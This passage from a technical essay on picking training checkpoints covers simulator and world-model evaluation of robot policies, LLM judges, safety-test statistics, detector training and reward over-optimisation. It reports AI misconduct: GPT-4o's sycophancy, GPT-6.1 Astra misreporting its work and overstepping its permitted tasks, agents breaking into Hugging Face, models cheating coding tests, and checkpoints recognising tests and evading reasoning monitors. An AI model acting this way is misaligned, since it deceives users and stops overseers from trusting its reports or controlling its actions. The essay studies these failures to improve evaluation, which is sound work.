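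where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. The formula takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages these over all $N$ policies.

In the invented run of six checkpoints, the offline estimate ranks two pairs in the wrong order: checkpoints 3 and 4, which differ by 2 points, and checkpoints 2 and 6, which differ by 11. The worst mistakes for checkpoints 1 to 6 are 0, 11, 2, 2, 0 and 11, so the MMRV is 26/6 = 4.3 points. The MMRV for training return is 14.7 points.

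A low MMRV also limits regret. If the policy that ranks first in the simulator is $r$ points worse than the best candidate, both policies have a maximum rank violation of at least $r$, so the MMRV is at least $2r/N$. Regret@1 is therefore at most $N/2$ times the MMRV.

The table shows MMRV, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Pearson correlation with real success for six policies on three tasks.

| Score | Picking up a can | Moving one object near another | Drawer | Average MMRV | Average correlation |
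|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared action error on held-out demonstrations | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.306 | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulator with randomly varied appearance | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Simulator with matched appearance | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.924 |

With six policies, the bound is three times the MMRV. Choosing by the matched simulator would lose at most 9 percentage points on the can task and at most 33 on the second task. For action error, the bound is above 90 points on every task, so it guarantees almost nothing.

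These six policies were fairly easy to tell apart. Three were checkpoints of RT-1, a Google robot policy, saved near the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. The others came from different models, and Cowling's results suggest that action error compares different kinds of policy poorly. The table is therefore good evidence that a simulator can separate weak policies from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank neighbouring checkpoints.

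Small visual mismatches also had large effects. Octo-Base, an open-source policy, succeeded in 0% of simulated attempts with the original arm colours and 29.3% with one of the tuned versions. Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. The weakness seen in simulation was therefore real, but an evaluator using the untuned arm would have rejected a working policy. In a drawer test with three policies, correcting only the background and the drawer raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, while correcting the arm as well lowered it to 0.050.

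A simulator can also test conditions that are missing from the demonstrations. New solid table colours lowered success by 4% on average in real trials and 2% in simulation, while new patterned tables lowered it by 25% and 24%. Cowling could have used a test like this to check for problems in dim light. But SIMPLER mostly covers rigid objects, and somebody has to build each scene. Li and colleagues don't propose it as a complete replacement for real trials.

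### Learned video models

A video *world model* is a neural network that generates the camera images that would follow a robot's actions, so evaluators don't have to build a scene by hand. The evaluator gives the policy a real starting image. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the robot succeeded.

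*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that this procedure preserved the relative ranking of policies. The model reproduced arm movements well but had trouble simulating realistic contact between the robot and objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) used Google's video generator Veo as the simulator.

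*RoboScape* (2025) has the test closest to checkpoint selection. It trained one policy to lift a cube, saved a checkpoint every 250 passes through the data until the policy stopped improving, and ran each checkpoint 100 times in the world model and 100 times in an ordinary simulator. Across checkpoints, the success rates in the two had a correlation of 0.953. However, the reference was itself a simulator, and the candidates ranged from barely trained to fully trained, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

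World models tend to flatter the policies they test. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated videos with simulator results for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. Ordinary world models often showed a failed grasp as a success. Their results followed the line

$$\text{generated success}=0.919\times\text{true success}+0.087,$$

so a policy with a true success rate of 10% appeared to succeed 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% appeared to succeed 91% of the time. This mainly matters for absolute estimates, because the order stays the same.

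A world model can rank checkpoints in the wrong order if they fail in different ways. Suppose checkpoint A succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise stands still, while B succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise narrowly misses the object. If the world model wrongly predicts a grasp in a third of B's misses, B appears to succeed 63% of the time and ranks above A.

Extra training on the outcomes of different robot actions cut the world models' average error in predicted success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 points, and the rank correlation over all 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty was 0.937. That correlation partly measures how well the predictions separate easy tasks from hard ones. Choosing a policy for one task requires the correlation among policies on that task, which could be lower. The world models also received complete action sequences, so the policies did not have to react to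 generated images.

There is less evidence of agreement with real robots. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks, with 11 generated and 5 real attempts per policy and task. Its improved model tracked the real ranking better than the baseline did, although both made the tasks look easier than they were. A random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, the measured success rate of a policy with a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of 22 percentage points after five attempts.

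The world model's settings can also change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. These models generate each image in a number of refinement steps, and using fewer steps saves computation. With only two steps, Octo ranked above OpenVLA, another open-source policy, in the world models trained only to reconstruct images, the reverse of their order on the real robot. Two models trained to make the sequence of images predictable over time kept the real order. An evaluator who uses fewer steps to save computation should therefore check that this doesn't change the ranking.

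*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models, using 324,000 short generated segments. An episode took 20 to 30 segments, so this is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes, which people rated by whether the outcome matched the real one. The models that kept following the robot's actions over a long episode were the best evaluators. According to the paper, realistic images are not enough. Errors still build up from segment to segment, much as a policy's own errors do from step to step.

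The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but still help to rank policies. That conclusion depends on which policies the researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. So a team that has checked its simulator against real trials of earlier checkpoints should run some real trials again after changing how it trains.

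### Held-out prompts and how to mark them

For a language model, the usual test is to have every checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts, with the instructions and decoding settings planned for deployment. The evaluator then scores the answers.

If each question has one correct answer, a program can compare it with the model's final answer. This takes little compute and gives the same answer the same mark every time. But the program gives full marks to a checkpoint that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, and it may reject "one half" when the stored answer is 0.5. If the questions are public, the model may also have seen them during its original training. For code, the program usually runs tests, which a model can sometimes pass by cheating, as Khalifa and colleagues' models did.

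Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, but a *reward model* can still score the answers. It is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. If it also supplied the training reward, it has the same weakness as the grader in *PragReST* and will miss any fault that it rewarded in training. A second reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is more likely if different people supplied its training data.

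The evaluator can also give the question, the answer and a marking guide to another language model, called a *judge*. The evaluator can easily have a judge check for something specific, such as whether an answer admits uncertainty. However, a judge may favour long or confident answers. As with a world model that shows failed grasps succeeding, a judge's errors are most harmful when they favour one checkpoint over another.

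People should therefore mark a sample of answers and compare their marks with the judge's. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* describes this kind of check on a judge of robot videos, using 48 real episodes, half of them successes. A sample this small can reveal that a judge is very inaccurate, but not that it is slightly biased. If the judge wrongly passed 10% of failures, an estimate of that rate from 24 failures would have a standard error of 6 percentage points. The sample should include answers from several checkpoints, especially the one that scored highest.

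The results of all three scoring methods also depend on which prompts are in the set. A checkpoint that does well on single questions can still do badly in a long conversation, and its score won't reflect any behaviour that the prompts don't trigger.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-documented case, good scores led OpenAI to release a bad update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were geared to pleasing users even when this harmed them. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

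OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates at the time. The company ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model to look for problems that the scores might not show. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the candidate in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one.

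The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a vague impression, and it chose to launch.

The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

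OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a reason to test the exact checkpoint that will be released, even if the team has already tested each change separately.

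It also explains why the A/B test gave so little protection. The test went further than any offline test by using real people in the real product, but its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings that had entered the training reward. More users would have made the measurement more precise without showing whether the answers were good for them.

OpenAI concluded that it should have given more weight to the testers. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence, and to add tests for sycophancy. The lesson is sensible, but it comes from one failure, and nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A more modest rule would be to hold the release while someone turns the unease into a specific test. In this case, the test might have given both versions a few dozen conversations in which the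 user is angry or mistaken.

### What a pass is worth

A safety test works best as a *screen* that removes checkpoints that fail, without ranking those that pass. If the evaluator averaged safety and usefulness into one score, a checkpoint with a dangerous fault could still score well by being very useful.

How much a pass lowers the risk depends on the test and on how common the fault was beforehand. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a flawed model, and that the test catches a flawed checkpoint 80% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 10% of the time. After one pass, the probability that the checkpoint is flawed is

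$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.9}=\frac{0.06}{0.69}\approx 9\%.$$

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed models it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that how much a 97% pass rate reassures us depends on this sensitivity. In its example, the risk that a model is flawed despite passing is 16% at a sensitivity of 60% and about 0.5% at 99%. To measure sensitivity, researchers need models they know to be flawed. They can make some by deliberately training in a fault, although natural faults may be harder to catch than artificial ones.

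Testing several checkpoints from the same run can waste most of the benefit. Suppose that a flawed run gives all ten of its checkpoints the flaw, and that the evaluator tests them one after another until one passes. The test's mistakes are independent. A sound run will almost certainly produce a pass, but a flawed run will also do so with probability $1-0.8^{10}=89\%$. The risk after a pass is then

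$$\frac{0.3\times0.89}{0.3\times0.89+0.7}\approx 28\%,$$

hardly better than the original 30%.

Ignoring earlier failures is a mistake because the risk depends on them. If the first checkpoint passes, the risk is 9%. If the first fails and the second passes, it is 43%, and after two failures and a pass it is 86%. The 28% is an average over such sequences. Testing all ten checkpoints and requiring at least six passes would cut the risk to about 0.3%, because a sound run should pass about nine tests and a flawed run about two.

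That last figure holds only if the test's mistakes on different checkpoints are independent. If none of the test's prompts touch on a flaw, the test will probably miss it in all ten checkpoints. Ten passes then provide no more evidence than one, and the risk is 9% again. Running different tests is more informative than running the same test on neighbouring checkpoints.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

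A developer can test a model for *misalignment*, which here means pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If the model fails, the developer can discard it or train it to pass. An Alignment Forum essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), argues that these two responses have very different results.

In the essay's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make that model pass.

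If the developer adds the detector to the training objective, training will probably find that small change. The model will then pass, but the chance that it is aligned will still be about 10%. Suppose the developer instead runs the detector only after training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. The first model to pass is then a random draw from the models that pass, half of which are aligned, so it has a 50% chance of being aligned.

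The essay illustrates the difference with an analogy. Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and she finds one by asking strangers to translate a phrase and paying the first who can. Bob announces the same test and prize on a poster, so people look up the phrase before they reach him, and the winner probably doesn't speak French.

The argument has limits, which the essay acknowledges. Real developers use test results to decide what to try next, which is a stronger search than drawing models at random, and they can overfit to the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, rejecting models that fail raises the chance of alignment only to about 2%. Several independent detectors could help. In the original example, a model that passed two would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

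A commenter objected that training ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently, since alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying ideas until one passes will then get an aligned model about 10% of the time, so rejecting the models that fail gains nothing, as with the ten checkpoints that share a flaw.

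A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the claim that training on a detector is always worse. It starts from Bayes' rule in odds form. With $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test",

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may raise the second, if rewarding good behaviour early in training makes the model better. In the essay's example, rejection gives odds of 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50% chance that the model is aligned. Suppose training on the test makes the test useless, so the first factor falls to 1. The chance then equals the share of aligned models, so training is better than rejection if it raises that share to 60%, but worse if it raises it only to 20%.

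Training models until one passes is also expensive. In the essay's example only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average. At the reply's hypothetical price of $10 billion per run, few organisations would discard several models. According to the reply, the developer should also learn from each failure which training ideas are bad, instead of drawing again from the same list.

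The original essay is right that rejecting a finished checkpoint does not teach a model to fool the test. But the odds it gives hold only if candidates fail independently, and checkpoints from the same run do not. If the checkpoints share a flaw, the developer needs to start a new run with a changed recipe or use the fallback policy. Researchers could test part of the dispute by training a model with a known flaw against one detector, then measuring how often the flaw remains and whether other detectors still find it.

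The reply also suggests testing earlier in training, when a weaker model may be less able to get around the test. This is a reason to score old checkpoints even if nobody intends to deploy them. If the early checkpoints fail and the late ones pass, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to recognize the test.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

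Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better in other ways, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* mentions that it had overcome an earlier tendency to be lazy. OpenAI could reject this trade-off because GPT-6 Astra was already in use and could serve as the fallback.

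After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A model that scores 0% may still overstep occasionally. If it oversteps in none of 100 independent test cases, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

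The decision looks like the reverse of the one about GPT-4o, since bad test results outweighed the model's other improvements. But the warnings in 2026 were also clearer, because OpenAI had measured a decline in behaviour that had recently caused a serious incident, whereas in 2025 a few testers had only a vague feeling that something was off.

OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and continue reinforcement learning on it, according to Asianet Newsable. This falls somewhere between rejecting a model and training it to pass. If the extra training targets the failed tests, passing them later will be weaker evidence than if the model had never trained on them. Passing new tests of the same behaviour would be more convincing.

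GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI evidently accepted some decline there, so it did not require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on every test.

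### When a checkpoint recognises the test

A test result only predicts deployment behaviour if the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The late checkpoints, which developers usually want to release, were therefore the hardest to test.

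Suppose that these figures are the shares of test episodes in which each checkpoint recognises the test, and that it always behaves well when it does. Suppose also that both checkpoints misbehave in 10% of the other episodes. The early checkpoint then misbehaves in 9.8% of all test episodes and the late one in 7.9%. Anyone comparing the two would think that training had made the model safer, although its behaviour in deployment had not changed.

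Higher awareness also makes a pass less reliable. If the test that catches 80% of flawed checkpoints consists of a single episode and achieves that rate at 2% awareness, it catches only 65% at 20.6% awareness, and the risk after a pass rises from 9% to 14%. This loss is moderate, but the calculation assumes that awareness is spread evenly over the episodes. If the model recognises mainly the scenarios designed to tempt it, the test could miss nearly every flawed checkpoint at the same average awareness.

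The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes awareness harder to measure, since reasoning is an obvious place to look for it. Commenting on the card, thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without showing it, and that unchanged scores on alignment tests therefore mean developers are losing ground. That may be too strong, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. But unchanged scores are weaker evidence that behaviour is unchanged when awareness has risen.

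Tests that resemble ordinary work should be harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. An evaluator can also set aside the episodes in which a checkpoint shows signs of knowing it is being tested. In the example above, the rate among the remaining episodes would be 10% for both checkpoints, so the evaluator would see that the apparent improvement came from awareness of the test. This works only when that awareness is visible, so a late checkpoint that passes without mentioning a test may still have recognised it.

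## Early or late checkpoints

Late checkpoints have usually learned more of the task, but evaluation awareness makes them harder to test. Early checkpoints have had less time to memorise their training data or exploit a wrong reward, and they are closer to the policy that produced the logs. Which of these matters most depends largely on whether the policy had a reward it could exploit.

### Why early checkpoints are easier to score

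The usual measure of how far training has moved a language model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that checkpoint $\pi$ writes, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. It is zero at the start and grows as the checkpoint comes to prefer answers that the starting model would rarely give. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. At 2 nats, the checkpoint's answers are typically about e² ≈ 7 times as probable under the checkpoint as under the starting model.

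If the starting model wrote the logged answers, the ratio inside the logarithm is the importance weight from reweighting. The mean squared weight is then at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so $n$ logged answers have an effective sample size of at most about

$$n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With 1,000 answers, the effective sample size is 135 at a KL divergence of 2 nats and less than one at 8 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when training did not penalise it. A run at 2 nats would therefore reach about 8 nats after twice as many steps. Reweighting can score little beyond the early checkpoints of such a run.

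Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying importance weights, but it is still less reliable when a late checkpoint takes actions that the log does not cover. However, selection by Bellman error did better on late candidates than on early ones in Liu and colleagues' Breakout test, so early checkpoints are not easier for every method.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as training on a proxy continues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to score well on one of these reward models. They defined the large model's score as the true reward, so they could measure it throughout training.

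The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$a-b\log d-b=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log d^{*}=\frac ab-1.$$

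With $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, $\log d^{*}=2.33$ and $d^{*}\approx10.3$. This is a KL divergence of about 106 nats, or roughly half a nat per token for a 200-token answer. The gain peaks at $b\,d^{*}\approx3.1$ and falls back to zero at $d\approx28$. The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. At $x$ times the ideal distance, the policy achieves a fraction $x(1-\log x)$ of the best possible gain, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. It loses 15% at half the ideal distance and 39% at twice the distance. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and these figures also apply to training for half or twice as long.

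An evaluator cannot get $b$ from the training log and would have to estimate it from independent scores of several checkpoints. The position of the peak is sensitive to $b$. If $b$ were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would be at 20.1, and if it were 0.35, at 6.4. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 10.3 would lose only about 15% in either case.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point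 above average in true reward. Training harder on this proxy would still raise the true reward, but only half as fast as the proxy score.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so the true reward peaked later and at a higher value. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

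Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the training reward. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting new human judgements during the run should also help, because the reward model can then train on the policy's newer answers. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances from each stage can be added together, retraining the reward model over $k$ equal stages multiplies the distance at the peak by $k$. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

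### What later work found

*Direct alignment* methods have the same problem, even though they train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers as a stand-in for the true reward and found that the same formula fitted well. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.

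It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain is lost by stopping late. A policy at twice the ideal distance loses all of the gain on a quadratic curve that starts at zero, but 39% under Gao and colleagues' formula. A policy at half the ideal distance loses 25% on the quadratic curve. Both curves favour stopping a little early when the peak is uncertain.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve:

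$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, letting the policy move further cannot raise the limit and may mean exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

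With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful KL divergence from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain by only 37%. More labels therefore justify only a somewhat later checkpoint.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated up to 8,192 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In the main test, the best true gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ very closely ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better, so the exact form is uncertain. A straight line in $M$ fitted badly (0.571).

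They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning, and the largest KL divergence from picking one of 8,192 answers is about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. So the figures in nats are no guide to when a reinforcement learning run should stop, though the logarithmic limit is useful for deciding whether more data would help.

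All of these curves are smooth, so they can miss sudden failures. A curve fitted to the earliest checkpoints in Khalifa and colleagues' study would not have predicted the abrupt cheating that followed. Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail if a policy becomes able to deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### Rules for when to stop

After a run finishes, an evaluator can still apply a stopping rule by keeping the checkpoint at which the rule would have stopped training. The simplest rule is a limit on KL divergence, set from earlier runs with the same reward model and training method. Gao and colleagues' result on policy size suggests that an evaluator could use a run with a small policy to set the limit for a larger one, but they compared only two sizes. The limit should not be reused for another training method, because methods differ greatly in how much they gain per nat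 of KL divergence.

In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) use the critic's average prediction on the logged data to choose a checkpoint for robots trained with CQL, the cautious algorithm in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the average rises and then falls during training, they treat the fall as a sign of overfitting and choose a checkpoint near the peak. If the training losses stay high instead, the network is probably too small or too restricted, and the remedy is to change the network rather than the checkpoint.

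A critic's values are usually too high to compare policies from different algorithms, but this rule needs only the shape of one curve. If the log records clicks, the critic predicts only clicks, so its curve won't show that users are unhappy with what they watch. If the algorithm does nothing to limit overestimation, the predictions may keep rising.

#### A rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that prevents the true reward from falling, provided the evaluator can bound the proxy's error. Like Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the rule relies on return being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The rewards and these counts can each be written as a vector, and the proxy's error is the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and true reward vectors, after removing differences that cannot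 affect how policies rank.

Early in training, a policy can change its counts in almost exactly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Later it reaches limits, such as already taking an action every time it can, and has to move in a less direct way. Each unit of movement then raises the proxy by less. If the movement is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, some true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy could be falling once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to keep the first checkpoint $\pi_i$ for which

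$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert,$$

where $F^{\pi}$ is the vector of counts and $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the fastest possible rise in the proxy per unit of movement.

Suppose the angle is at most $\theta=30°$, so $\sin\theta=0.5$. If successive checkpoints gain at 90%, 70% and 40% of the fastest possible rate, the evaluator accepts the first two changes and rejects the third. With $\theta$ near 90°, the rule would stop almost immediately.

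Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

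The rule gives up large gains because it guards against a fall in any true reward within the chosen angle. In about four experiments out of five, fully optimising the proxy would not have caused such a fall. The rule makes sense where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain, as with a medical device, but not as a general way to find the best checkpoint.

It is also hard to apply. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the evaluator assumed, and estimating the angle requires some knowledge of the true reward, for example from expert judgements. Measuring the counts from rollouts can take a lot of computation and give noisy results, and a language model has too many possible texts for an exact calculation. The tests compared policies optimised with different strengths, not successive checkpoints of a neural network.

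#### A detector for unusual answers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a detector that needs no true reward. It relies on a special reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and whose training discourages it from keeping information unrelated to human preferences. To score a checkpoint, the evaluator would:

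1. Collect answers from the starting model and from the checkpoint, and compress them all with the reward model.
2. Calculate the average and spread of the starting model's answers.
3. Measure how far each of the checkpoint's answers is from that average, relative to the usual spread in each direction.
4. Flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should be that far away.
5. Report the share of flagged answers.

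The distance in step 3 is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If answers typically vary by 2 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 units is normal in the first direction but very unusual in the second.

In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. With an ordinary reward model, GPT-4 also preferred the trained model's answers less often late in training. GPT-4 identified some answers as reward hacking because they were overcautious, off the point or repetitive, and these were consistently far from the starting model's answers.

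Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of flagged answers for early stopping. An evaluator could keep the last checkpoint before that share rises sharply. If a checkpoint behaves like the starting model, about 5 of 500 answers should be flagged by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2, so 15 flagged answers would be a clear change.

The method detects any clear difference from the starting model, so it could flag a new skill as well as a fault. In the published tests, answers that GPT-4 judged normal stayed close to the original ones after training, but faults that GPT-4 does not recognise could have gone uncounted. The method also needs the special reward model, because answers that looked unusual in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking.

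### Can validation data beat the last checkpoint?

In supervised fine-tuning there is no reward model to exploit, so the main reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint is overfitting. Chang and colleagues tested whether validation data can identify a checkpoint that is better than the last one. Their main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and about 2,700 training examples per run. They compared three ways to choose:

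- *Generated accuracy*: have each checkpoint answer the validation questions and choose the one with the most correct answers.
- *Checkpoint agreement*: find the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, and choose the checkpoint that gives it most often. This needs no correct answers.
- *Validation likelihood*: choose the checkpoint that gives the reference solutions the highest probability per token, which is the same as choosing the lowest validation loss.

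They varied the number of validation examples from 32 to a full set of 305 to 313, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. They also trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with 32 or 1,024 validation questions and 4,000 test questions. They set the procedure for these new runs before training and chose the checkpoints before testing, so the results are stronger evidence than the mathematics analysis, which reused runs whose results already existed.

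The table shows differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns use the full validation set.

| Runs | Rule | Full set instead of 32 examples | Compared with validation likelihood | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
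| | Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| | Validation likelihood | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
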